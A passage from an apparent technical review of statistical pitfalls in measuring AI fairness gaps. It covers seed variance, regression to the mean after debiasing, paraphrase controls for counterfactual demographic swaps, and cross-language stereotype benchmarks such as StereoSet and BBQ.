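Unstable training can also widen the average gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts, whose names have special meanings here. "Noise" is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available information. "Bias" is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction, over many possible training sets, differs from the best one. "Variance" is the error that arises because individual trained versions depart from the typical prediction. The gap splits in the same way:

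gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

With invented figures for squared error:

| Source of error | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Bias | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 22 | 9 |

A more flexible model might remove the 1 point due to bias, and more training data would reduce the 4 points due to variance. The developer needs better information about the people in group B to reduce the 4 points due to noise without making predictions worse for group A. Training many models and averaging their gaps would still give a gap of 9, because variance adds to group B's error in every model. Averaging the models' predictions instead would reduce the variance.

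Chen and colleagues used the Adult census records to test the effect of more training data. The gap between men and women in the false negative rate fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. Their variance comes from drawing different training sets, so it is a different quantity from Ganesh's variation between seeds. Both kinds of instability tend to be worse for groups with few training examples.

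When two models make predictions about the same people from the same information, the noise is the same for both. It cancels when one signed gap is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the gaps comes entirely from bias and variance. Chen and colleagues describe this cancellation as general, but under their formulas it is exact only for squared error.

If predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the formula multiplies the noise by a factor that depends on the model. Suppose 10% of outcomes go against the best prediction. A model that always makes the best prediction is wrong 10% of the time, and all of that error is noise. A model that makes the best prediction in only 75% of its training runs is wrong 30% of the time, and the formula assigns 25 percentage points to variance and 5 to noise. The noise term shrinks because the worse predictions are sometimes right by luck.

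A group gap can also stay stable while decisions about individuals change from one model to the next. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 models trained on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The models split roughly evenly on about 20% of the predictions, so the outcomes for those defendants depended on which model was trained.

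### Retraining word embeddings

The word-embedding association test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, is modelled on the Implicit Association Test. It uses the similarity between word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, in place of response times. To test whether mathematics is more strongly associated with men than the arts are, a researcher calculates

association of a word = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

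test score = (average association of mathematics words − average association of arts words) / standard deviation of the associations

The test score is therefore a difference of differences. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, studied the first step, the association of individual words. They trained 32 sets of embeddings, each with a different seed, for every combination of three text collections and two training algorithms. They scored words against 23 gender pairs, such as "father" and "mother".

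Retest reliability across seeds was above 0.6 for most words and gender pairs, though rare words were more likely to have very low values. Consistency within lists of eight related words was also mostly acceptable, with a Cronbach's alpha (a general form of KR-20) of at least 0.7, but it depended on the training text. The mathematics list was consistent in embeddings trained on a science forum but often inconsistent in those trained on a history forum.

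The choice of scoring rule caused more inconsistency. Du and colleagues compared the association formula with a rule that projects each word onto the line between a male and a female word, and with one that counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. Scores from different rules correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words, so the rules gave broadly similar results for which words lean male. But for a given word, they often gave different results for which gender pairs showed more bias, and retraining with more seeds would not resolve this.

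For each word, the retest reliability measures how consistently the gender pairs are ordered when the embeddings are retrained. It does not measure whether the test can be used to determine which of two sets of embeddings is more biased.

### Regression to the mean after debiasing

Debiasing gains are gain scores, so Cronbach and Furby's objection applies to them: chance error in the first measurement can later look like improvement. Suppose models of a certain kind have an average gap of 5 points, the reliability of one measurement is 0.5, and a developer picks a model with a measured gap of 12. If the true gaps and errors follow bell curves, then

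expected gap on remeasurement = average + reliability × (measured gap − average)

which is 5 + 0.5 × (12 − 5), or 8.5 points. The gap shrinks by 3.5 points on average even if the developer does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. If a repair really removes 3 points, the next measurement will average 5.5 and the apparent gain will be 6.5, more than twice the true one.

An untreated control group keeps regression to the mean from being mistaken for an effect of the repair. The developer selects several models with large measured gaps, repairs a random half of them and remeasures them all. Both halves regress equally on average, so the difference between them shows the repair's effect. With only one model, the developer can measure it again before the repair, using new prompts, and use that second measurement instead of the original 12 as the baseline for calculating the gain.

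A second baseline is not enough if the repair involves retraining. Imagine that the measured gaps in the example have a variance of 16, with 4 from lasting differences between training methods, 4 from seeds and 8 from measurement error. The expected gap then depends on what the developer repeats:

| Action, with no debiasing | Share of variance that carries over | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the same model again | (4 + 4)/16 = 0.50 | 8.5 |
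| Train a new model with the same method and a new seed | 4/16 = 0.25 | 6.75 |

A useless debiasing step that requires training from scratch would therefore appear to reduce the gap from 12 to 6.75. To check whether the step itself reduced the gap, the developer also has to retrain without it, preferably with several seeds. If the debiasing step is a round of fine-tuning, the control is the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary data.

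Sellam and colleagues continued training all 25 of their BERT models on text with some of the gendered pronouns swapped. They avoided regression to the mean by including every model, not only the most biased ones. The average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Because they compared each model with its own earlier version, differences between seeds did not obscure the effect. They did not test the effect of extra training on ordinary text, so some of the drop could come from the additional training itself.

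They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. The correlation was a further 0.064 lower, with a p-value of 0.132. When they accounted for the choice of seeds but treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the p-value was 0.005. Someone who considered only the seeds would have reported an improvement that might not hold for other occupations.

Training a model with many random seeds and keeping the one with the smallest fairness gaps is a poor way to reduce bias. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) trained classifiers on intensive-care notes with 1,000 pairs of seeds, then looked for seeds that gave both good performance and small gaps. The selected models were not significantly better on new patients. In most tasks, fairness on the patients used for selection correlated little or not at all with fairness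 on the new ones. Ganesh and colleagues cite this study as a test of bias mitigation techniques, but seed selection was the only technique it tested.

Small samples explain much of that result. The test set for predicting deaths in hospital included only 49 Asian patients. When Amir and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, results for the larger groups became similarly variable. Yahia and colleagues advise against choosing random seeds to reduce bias, because the seeds that scored most neutral on CrowS-Pairs did not score most neutral on StereoSet.

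Comparisons can be misleading even with a fixed seed, because the software can perform calculations in a slightly different order each time. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, a study of 22 debiasing techniques, reports fairness differences of up to 12.6% between training runs with identical settings and seeds. Most of the techniques also had drawbacks, such as lower accuracy or more variable fairness.

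### Noise in measuring a finished model

Sellam and colleagues distinguish a training procedure from an "artifact", which is one finished model. Variation between seeds matters for claims about the procedure but not for claims about the artifact. If the provider replaces a released model with a retrained version, users have to measure the fairness gap again. Otherwise, the only noise in the gap comes from measuring it.

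Difference scores can vary widely even when a model is not retrained. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) had three finished models answer 100 political questions again, changing only the random choices made in generating the answers. It subtracted a bias score for centrist sources from one for right-leaning sources. The models' overall bias scores hardly changed, but this difference changed sign for two of them. For Qwen2-7B it was −3.7, −1.7 and +5.7 points in three repetitions, and for DeepSeek-7B it was +11.0 in the main run but −10.1 and −6.1 when repeated. For TxGemma-9B it was always positive.

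Fairness gaps vary less when they are averaged over more material. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports the ratio of outcomes for Black and White users, averaged over several tasks and ways of indicating race. The ratio's standard deviation between repetitions was only 0.002 for one model and 0.015 for another.

Generating new test materials adds more noise. In a hiring test from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model rewrote the variations in the applications three times for each of nine characteristics. The measured effect never changed direction, and its standard deviation averaged 0.64 points. But the estimated advantage for applicants with better Spanish was 2.6 points with one set of variations and 0.7 with another.

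## Group swaps compared with harmless rewordings

A counterfactual swap is a small experiment that changes only the group marker in a prompt. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of advice from language models, gives the usual justification that identity is the only difference between the two prompts. But changing the marker also changes the wording, and language models often change their answers when the wording changes. Patients may likewise improve after taking any pill, so medical researchers give a control group a placebo. Most swap experiments have no equivalent control, such as a harmless rewording that keeps the group the same.

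### What a swap changes besides the group

Even a simple swap takes some care. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a fixed list of word pairs, such as "mother" and "father". "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so a rule uses the surrounding words to choose between them. The program skips phrases like "White House", where the colour does not describe a person. It does not change names, so a patient called Mary could become "he". It also swaps words that refer to people other than the patient. A language model could handle these cases better, but might introduce other demographic changes.

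A prompt can convey a patient's gender through a pronoun, a name or the word "female", and each version may affect the answer differently. If so, even a flawless swap can't measure "the effect of the patient's gender" as a single number. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in terms of causal inference. Researchers can restrict their claim to one exact edit, check that many versions give the same result, or estimate an average over versions. Yang and colleagues did something close to the third. They measured how much gender edits change a model's answers on average, then compared this with the effect of edits that should make no difference.

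Their first example uses 919 diagnosis questions in which gender doesn't matter clinically, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The second figure suggests that almost any small edit would have changed about as many answers, so the first does not by itself show that the diagnosis depends on gender for one patient in seven.

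The two rates are not significantly different (p = 0.272), but gender could still account for about 3 extra changes per 100 questions, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference. In a larger DeepSeek-R1 model, the swap changed 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase changed 6.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.038). The larger model changed its answers less often after either edit, but the evidence that it reacted to gender was stronger.

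### A paraphrase of the same size

The more of a prompt the researcher rewrites, the more answers change. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, descriptions of 100 patients and asked whether each patient could manage at home. Paraphrasing changed 6% of the answers when it altered 5% of the tokens (words and word fragments), and 14% when it altered 60%. A gender swap may alter only a few tokens, so comparing it with a complete rewrite would make it look harmless.

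They therefore matched the paraphrase to the swap. For each prompt, they calculated the share of tokens that the swap changed, then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original until the paraphrase changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. The model had up to 50 attempts, with feedback after each. If none matched, they usually kept the closest one that changed a smaller share than the swap. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase turned "somewhat intense" into "fairly intense".

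Matching worked for 196 of the 200 gender edits in this dataset. It worked much worse for edits to a patient's writing style, which often changed more than half of the text. Among edits that changed over 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases matched. The rest changed too little of the text, which made the control too lenient.

As a simpler control, they also put an irrelevant sentence in front of the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

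### The MedPerturb results

The 100 descriptions come from MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that changes in gender and writing style affected language models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two Llama models and the new controls. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound uncertain, and adding colourful language. After each edit, the models answered yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed resources such as lab tests.

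They compared answers before and after each edit in five ways:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of prompts where the answer changed |
| Mutual information | How much the old answers reveal about the new ones |
| Phi coefficient | Correlation between the old and new answers |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Distance between the old and new answer probabilities, from 0 to 1 |
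| Kullback–Leibler divergence | A similar distance with no upper limit |

The first three use only the final answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate does not change, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0 to about 0.02.

For the two divergences, the researchers calculated a difference for each prompt:

excess change = change after the group edit − change after the paraphrase

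They then tested whether its average was above zero. For the other three measures, which each give one number for the whole dataset, they bootstrapped the prompts. Because each measure involved 12 tests per model, they required a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

Five of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model. Both style edits looked much more influential when compared with the single added sentence, partly because they changed far more text. The gender edits did not pass this easier test either.

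The method can detect a large effect. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%. When they added one year to the patient's age and asked the same question, nine of the ten tests found no excess change, and the tenth was borderline (p = 0.046). These checks show that the method doesn't constantly produce false positives, but not whether it would detect a small effect.

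A comparison of flip rates across 100 patients probably wouldn't detect a moderate effect of gender. If paraphrases flip 6% of answers and gender swaps flip answers independently of the paraphrases, the swaps would have to flip roughly 18% to reach the strict threshold. In simulations, the two divergences detected moderate effects far more often than the other measures. Their advantage was greatest when nearly every answer was the same, as when the smaller model recommended resources for 99 of the 100 patients.

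### Amount and direction of change

Flip rates have another weakness besides ignoring small changes in probability. They count changes in both directions and add them up. A signed average subtracts changes in one direction from changes in the other. With 100 invented hiring decisions, the two can give opposite impressions:

| Model | Yes to no after swapping to a woman's name | No to yes | Flip rate | Signed change in hiring |
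|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0 points |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6% | −6 points |

Model A is less stable, but only model B disadvantages women on average. Noise inflates both flip rates and absolute fairness gaps, but it tends to cancel in a signed average. However, real effects in opposite directions also cancel, for example if model A disadvantages women applying for engineering jobs and men applying for nursing jobs.

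Yang and colleagues found a clear signed effect in a set of short biographies of professors and nurses. They asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession and measured the log-odds of "professor", meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse". They then fitted

log-odds after the swap − log-odds after the paraphrase = β × direction + error

where the direction is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. In the larger model, β was about −0.5, with an extremely small p-value.

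For a model undecided between the two professions, a drop of 0.5 in log-odds would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But these models were rarely undecided. Their log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 across biographies, so a drop of 0.5 seldom changed the answer. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, this difference was no longer significant for the 8B model (p = 0.093), while the signed effect remained highly significant. The bias is real, but it would hardly affect someone who uses only the models' final answers on this task.

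The difference between amount and direction also limits what their analysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, can show. They compared 14 demographic profiles with a white 60-year-old man across 70 scenarios. In Llama 3.1 70B, changing his race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 profile changes affected either Llama model's answers significantly more than paraphrasing did.

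All of those tests used measures that ignore direction. Imagine two edits with these effects on the log-odds of "yes":

| Edit | Half of the scenarios | Other half | Average size | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race swap | +1.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Paraphrase | +1.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Comparing only the sizes of the changes would not distinguish the race swap from a paraphrase, even though the swap helps the Black applicant in every scenario. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression is less suited to DiscrimEval because each contrast compares a category with one reference profile. But they could still have subtracted the log-odds after the paraphrase from the log-odds after the race swap and tested the average difference. Without that test, their result doesn't settle whether the Llama models favour Black applicants. They describe their work as a reanalysis on different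 models, not a contradiction of the original findings about Claude 2.0.

Signed averages need a control too, because a harmless edit can shift answers in a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues repeated the Q-Pain study, in which GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, decided whether to deny patients pain treatment. Five of 28 comparisons between race and gender groups were significant, and Asian men fared worst. But in tests of signed differences, 18 of the 28 paraphrases also significantly changed the probability of denial.

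Four of the five significant group differences came with a significant paraphrase effect, but that alone doesn't show that the two effects were equally large. A direct comparison is better evidence. Changing a white man to an Asian man altered the log-odds by −0.087 relative to the added sentence (p < 0.001), but by only −0.004 relative to a matched paraphrase (p = 0.427). Two Qwen3 models showed no significant race effect relative to either control.

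### Why rerunning the prompt is too weak a control

Many researchers estimate a noise floor by running the same prompt several times. This measures how often random sampling changes the answer, but not how a change in wording affects it. Yang and colleagues compared the two controls on MedPerturb. They collected ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each edited one, then tested whether the two sets differed by more than random sampling would explain.

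Four edits, three questions and two models gave 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the edit had a significant effect beyond sampling noise. In 12 of those 14, the effect did not significantly exceed that of the paraphrases on any measure. These 12 include the gender swap in the larger model on two of the three questions, where a researcher with only the rerun control would have reported a gender effect.

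The drop from 14 to 2 may exaggerate the difference between the controls. The rerun test used sampled answers, while the paraphrase test used answer probabilities or majority votes and applied a stricter comparison. Yang and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of these differences.

The effect of a swap also exceeds a rerun control more easily as a model becomes more consistent. For the question about managing at home, the gender swap changed the two Llama models' answers by almost the same amount, with divergences of 0.0201 and 0.0192. The change was significant only in the larger model, whose repeated answers varied less. If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, even the effect of changing a single comma could exceed the noise floor. Coupled sampling, which uses the same random numbers for both prompts, removes sampling noise but does not solve this problem.

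### Gender swaps in emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on records from a Boston emergency department. The models assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers added a first name to each record, then made a second version with the opposite gender and a name typical of that gender and the patient's race. Across 9,346 pairs, the urgency level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model.

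The researchers measured the noise floor by running 499 identical prompts twice through Gemini 3 Flash, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Two answers (0.4%) changed. They concluded that all five models reacted to gender far more than chance would explain. But they measured the floor for only one model, and through a different cloud service from the one they used for that model's main results.

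Another part of their data suggests that the floor is much higher for some models. In a "blind" condition, they removed the line with the patient's name, age and gender and made the remaining pronouns neutral. Nothing else differed within a pair, so both versions should have been identical, but some models still gave them different urgency levels very often.

One can also use the published ratios to separate amount from direction. The net shift below is the percentage of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent minus the percentage in which the man was:

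| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, blind | Net shift, gender swap | Net shift, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 | −0.3 |

DeepSeek's flip rate is almost the same with and without the patient's gender, so it provides no evidence of bias, but its net shift does. With gender included, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man less urgent in 3.8%, a difference of 4.4 points with a standard error of about 0.4. The shift disappears when the gender is removed. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10.

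Nemotron has by far the highest flip rate. Young and Matthews decided in advance to treat rates below 5% as random and rates above 15% as systematic bias. By that rule Nemotron is systematically biased, but its answers were even less consistent in the blind condition, where the two versions should have been the same. Most of its flips are probably due to instability, with a small shift against men. The blind condition is an imperfect measure of baseline noise, because removing the patient's age may make the task harder and the answers less consistent.

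The researchers also replaced names with others of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. This is a good control for name swaps between groups because both edits change the same part of the text. For DeepSeek, the same-group swaps changed 9.9% of urgency levels, with no clear direction. For Gemini, they changed 18.5%, more than the 11.7% for changing name and gender together. These two figures may not be comparable, because the same-group test ran through the second cloud service. If the researchers compared its answers with the original ones from the first service, the change of service could account for some of the 18.5%.

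Young and Matthews' results on fairness instructions also lack a control. Telling the models to ignore demographics raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1 Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. They interpret both increases as greater sensitivity to gender. Mistral's net shift hardly changed, from −0.5 to 0.8 points, so the instruction may just have made its answers less stable. GPT-4.1 Nano's net shift went from 0.5 to −4.2 points, so it did start to rate men as less urgent.

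### Choosing a harmless edit

The paraphrase control works only if the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. A patient with a "fairly intense" ache may be in slightly more pain than one with a "somewhat intense" ache, and a doctor might reasonably treat them differently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical description is guaranteed to keep its meaning. When a paraphrase changes the meaning, the noise floor is too high and the test may miss a real group effect. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the swap from the paraphrases, not as proof that the model is unbiased.

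Edits that change the same number of tokens can also differ in how important those tokens are. In the MedQA experiment, the gender swap changed words about the patient, while the paraphrase changed a randomly chosen sentence. Testing several paraphrases of each prompt would show how much the floor depends on the particular rewording.

Whether a system seems sensitive to names can depend on which control edit is used for comparison. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, examined a search system that scores how well professional profiles match a query. Replacing one person's name with another changed the score by an average of 11.4%, regardless of whether it rose or fell. Replacing text with invented strings changed it by 13.7%, and changing numbers changed it by 1.5%. The system therefore looks very sensitive to names when compared with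 the number changes, but not when compared with the invented strings. Neither comparison is decisive, because each type of edit used only five pairs of replacements and removing a recognisable name may not be socially neutral.

Sometimes a group effect clearly exceeds the control. In one test on five models, *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" at the same place in each prompt. On average, "standing" changed the models' F1 score by −0.008, "White" by +0.025 and "Black" by +0.102, so adding a word doesn't by itself explain the result. The 0.077 difference between "White" and "Black" can be interpreted without the neutral control, because both prompts have an extra word and the general effect of adding one cancels out. The two words could still differ in ways unrelated to race, which a single neutral word can't rule out.

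### Dividing by the spread of the differences

Once a swap has a reliable direction, researchers still have to decide whether the effect is large. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, show how the choice of scale can affect the answer. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had the models fill in a 68-item questionnaire about work as if they were those people. Then they changed one field in each profile and repeated the questionnaire. They calculated two effect sizes:

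standardised effect = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

shift = average difference / standard deviation among real people

The table gives the averages over all models and 12 scales:

| Field changed | Standardised effect | Shift | Difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial role | 1.07 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.17 | 0.06 | Not significant on any scale |

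The shift is the only measure on the same scale as the differences between real people. Judged by the shift, the models only slightly exaggerated the effect of being a manager. The comparison for education is weak, because only 15 of the real employees had no more than secondary education. Gender had little effect on the models' answers. The largest average gender shift in any model (0.15) was smaller than the smallest role shift (0.18).

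A small shift can produce a large standardised effect if it is similar for everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest standardised gender effect, 0.40, but its answers moved by only 0.10 of a human standard deviation, so the differences must have had a standard deviation of roughly 0.25. If they had varied four times as much between simulated people, the same shift would have produced a standardised effect of 0.10.

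The standardised effect also depends on how many times the researcher runs the model. If nearly all the variation in the differences is sampling noise, averaging four runs for each simulated person would halve the standard deviation of the differences. The standardised effect would then double from 0.40 to 0.80, while the shift stayed at 0.10. Kondapally and colleagues report effect sizes for dialect bias that have the same weakness.

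The standardised effect is still useful for deciding whether a shift is real. On a single scale with 100 simulated people, an effect of 0.40 corresponds to a t-statistic of 4, which would rarely occur by chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reran identical prompts and estimated that noise alone produces an average absolute effect of about 0.09. Seven of the 37 models stayed below that level for gender. Because the reruns didn't change the wording, some of the models above that level may be reacting to the edit itself and not to gender.

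## Whether stereotype gaps rank models and languages consistently

Harmless rewordings are also a useful control when researchers compare languages. Translating a bias benchmark changes its wording as well as its language, and a change of wording can move the score by itself. If a model scores lower on a Hindi translation than on the English original, the gap may not mean that the model is less biased in Hindi, although auditors often interpret it that way. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) measured how much rewording alone moves the score.

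### Ten models in eight languages

Kumar tested ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. The aim was to tell languages apart, so the language was the object of measurement. The test had 362 English items, of which 200 came from StereoSet and 125 from BBQ. Kumar wrote the other 37. Google Translate produced versions in seven more languages. Each item has a short context, a stereotyped continuation and a counter-stereotyped one, and its score is

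stereotype score = p(stereotyped) / (p(stereotyped) + p(counter-stereotyped))

where p is the model's typical probability per token. A score of 0.5 means no preference. This is a gap in another form, because the score depends only on the difference between the two average log-probabilities.

The models averaged 0.536 in English. In the other seven languages, every model's average was lower, in all 70 combinations of model and language:

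| Language | Average score | Drop below English | Models with a significant drop | Correlation of item scores with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.528 | 0.007 | 0 of 10 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.519 | 0.017 | 1 of 10 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 0.019 | 3 of 10 | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 0.020 | 5 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Korean | 0.510 | 0.026 | 5 of 10 | 0.13 |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 0.029 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 |
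| Hindi | 0.506 | 0.030 | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |

To find the noise floor, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English. This typically moved a model's average up or down by 0.008. Most of this change comes from the limited number of items. The change in one item's score had a standard deviation of about 0.20, so with 360 items, chance alone produces an average absolute change of 0.20 × √(2/(π × 360)), or about 0.008. Chance inflates absolute fairness gaps in the same way.

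If the language made no difference, an item's score would be as likely to rise after translation as to fall. To test for significance, Kumar flipped the signs of the item changes at random 20,000 times and counted how often the average change was as large as the real one. After a correction for running 70 tests, 28 of the drops were significant. None of the 30 comparisons between original and reworded English passed the same test.

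All ten models read the same translations, so one clumsy sentence can lower ten scores, and the 70 drops are not independent. When Kumar averaged the changes across models for each item and subtracted the effect of rewording, Hindi, Swahili and Korean still showed clear drops of 0.025 to 0.029. Arabic, Chinese and French were borderline, and Spanish showed no detectable drop. Most of the effect came from the StereoSet items. On the smaller BBQ and handwritten sets, no single language showed a significant drop.

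Gaps this small need many items. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap in one model and one language at the usual 5% level,

number of items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the item changes)² / gap²

With a standard deviation of 0.208, detecting a gap of 0.02 requires about 850 items, more than twice as many as Kumar had. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would require about 3,400. When Kumar added artificial shifts to the reworded English data, the test detected a shift of 0.04 in 70% of runs and a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. Because the test is so insensitive, the drops it does detect are likely to be overestimates.

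### How the average can fall without less bias

The drop in Hindi is probably real, but models could be just as biased in Hindi and have different biases. These invented scores show how:

| Item | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average distance from 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The Hindi average is perfectly neutral, yet the model's preferences are as strong as in English. They just don't follow the English labels.

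Kumar's results are similar. The average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and 0.11 to 0.16 in the other languages, except Hindi, where longer sentences diluted the effect of a single word. For an item about an elderly woman setting up a smartphone, the model Aya-23 gave the version in which she needs constant help a score of 0.83 in English, 0.88 in Chinese and 0.32 in Spanish.

Across items, a model's English scores correlated at 0.48 with its scores for the reworded English versions, but at only 0.23 with its scores for the translations. Noisy measurement in the other languages could also cause such a weak correlation, so Kumar had another language model reword the Hindi and Spanish items within each language. The scores before and after rewording correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish, so random noise in those languages can't explain their weak correlation with the English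 scores.

The scores of 0.84 in Hindi and 0.48 in English do not show that the test is more reliable in Hindi, because the Hindi and Spanish rewordings changed the items less. They kept the words that distinguish the two continuations and left 41% of the text fields unchanged, and only 129 Hindi and 101 Spanish items passed the checks. On the few dozen items where Kumar could compare these rewordings with similarly careful English ones, English preferences held up nearly as well after rewording.

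Bad translation is not the main cause either. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 69% of the translations fully preserved the contrast between the two continuations. Scores on those translations fell 0.018 further than scores on reworded English, compared with 0.020 for all translations, and their correlation with English scores was still only 0.27. Even a faithful translation can describe something that isn't a stereotype among speakers of the other language, because the benchmarks use stereotypes familiar to English speakers. If a model's preferences in Hindi are partly unrelated to those stereotypes, its average will move towards 0.5. A benchmark built from Indian stereotypes and translated into English might well show a drop in English instead.

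We can use the same scores to check whether the test ranks models consistently, although Kumar warns against choosing models on this basis. Across the ten models, average scores in English correlate at 0.82 with those in Spanish, −0.24 with Hindi and −0.37 with Swahili. With only ten models, the 95% interval for Hindi runs from about −0.76 to 0.46, so the true correlation could be moderately positive. Still, the English ranking doesn't usefully indicate which model is most stereotyped in Hindi. The Hindi averages range only from 0.496 to 0.512, so there is little difference between the models to rank.

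### Labelling errors

Some errors in a cross-language audit are programming mistakes. In one public release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, and a programmer can easily assume the reverse. In BBQ, the stereotyped answer depends on the group and on whether the question is negative, so a program that relies on the listed order of the answers assigns the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped roles at random. When Kumar put both mistakes back into the analysis, the English average fell to 0.490 and none of the 70 drops was significant. Anyone who saw only that version would have concluded that all the differences between languages were noise.

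Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, ranked languages differently. They gave GPT-4 translated BBQ questions and found the most bias in Arabic and Spanish and less in English and Chinese. The different model and score could explain the disagreement, but some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. When the question supplied the missing fact, GPT-4 was more than 90% accurate on nationality in every language, yet its nationality bias score was at least 0.50 in most of them. If the right answer matched the stereotype in half of the questions, a model that was 90% accurate could not score above 0.20. Either the 100 questions from each category were unbalanced, or the program misidentified some of the stereotyped answers.

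### When a model prefers both a stereotype and its opposite

A stereotype score can also point in the wrong direction within one language. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. The numbers are average log-probabilities per token, so a value closer to zero means that the model finds the words more likely:

| Group | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" | Good minus bad |
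|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 | 0.11 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 | −0.04 |
| Boys minus girls | −0.33 | −0.48 | 0.15 |

A test that uses only the first column gives −0.33, which suggests that the model associates girls with being good at math. The second column gives −0.48, which suggests that it associates girls with being bad at math. Both phrases are simply more likely after "Girls" in this model. Subtracting one difference from the other removes that general preference:

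(−0.33) − (−0.48) = 0.15

The result is slightly positive, so the model associates "good at math" (relative to "bad") more with boys, and the traditional test had the direction wrong. Stepanova and colleagues checked an average of 176 stereotypes per language in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and found this contradiction in 17–30% of them, depending on the model and language.

Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, found a similar problem in older models that fill in a missing word. StereoSet compares the probability of a stereotypical word, such as "lazy" in a sentence about women, with that of an opposite word, such as "diligent". As a control, Pikuliak and colleagues put another group in the same sentence. On the gender items, the model RoBERTa gave the stereotypical word the higher probability 71% of the time for the original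 group and 64% for the control group. Across the StereoSet categories and a new set of Slovak items, scores for the two groups correlated at 0.88 to 0.97.

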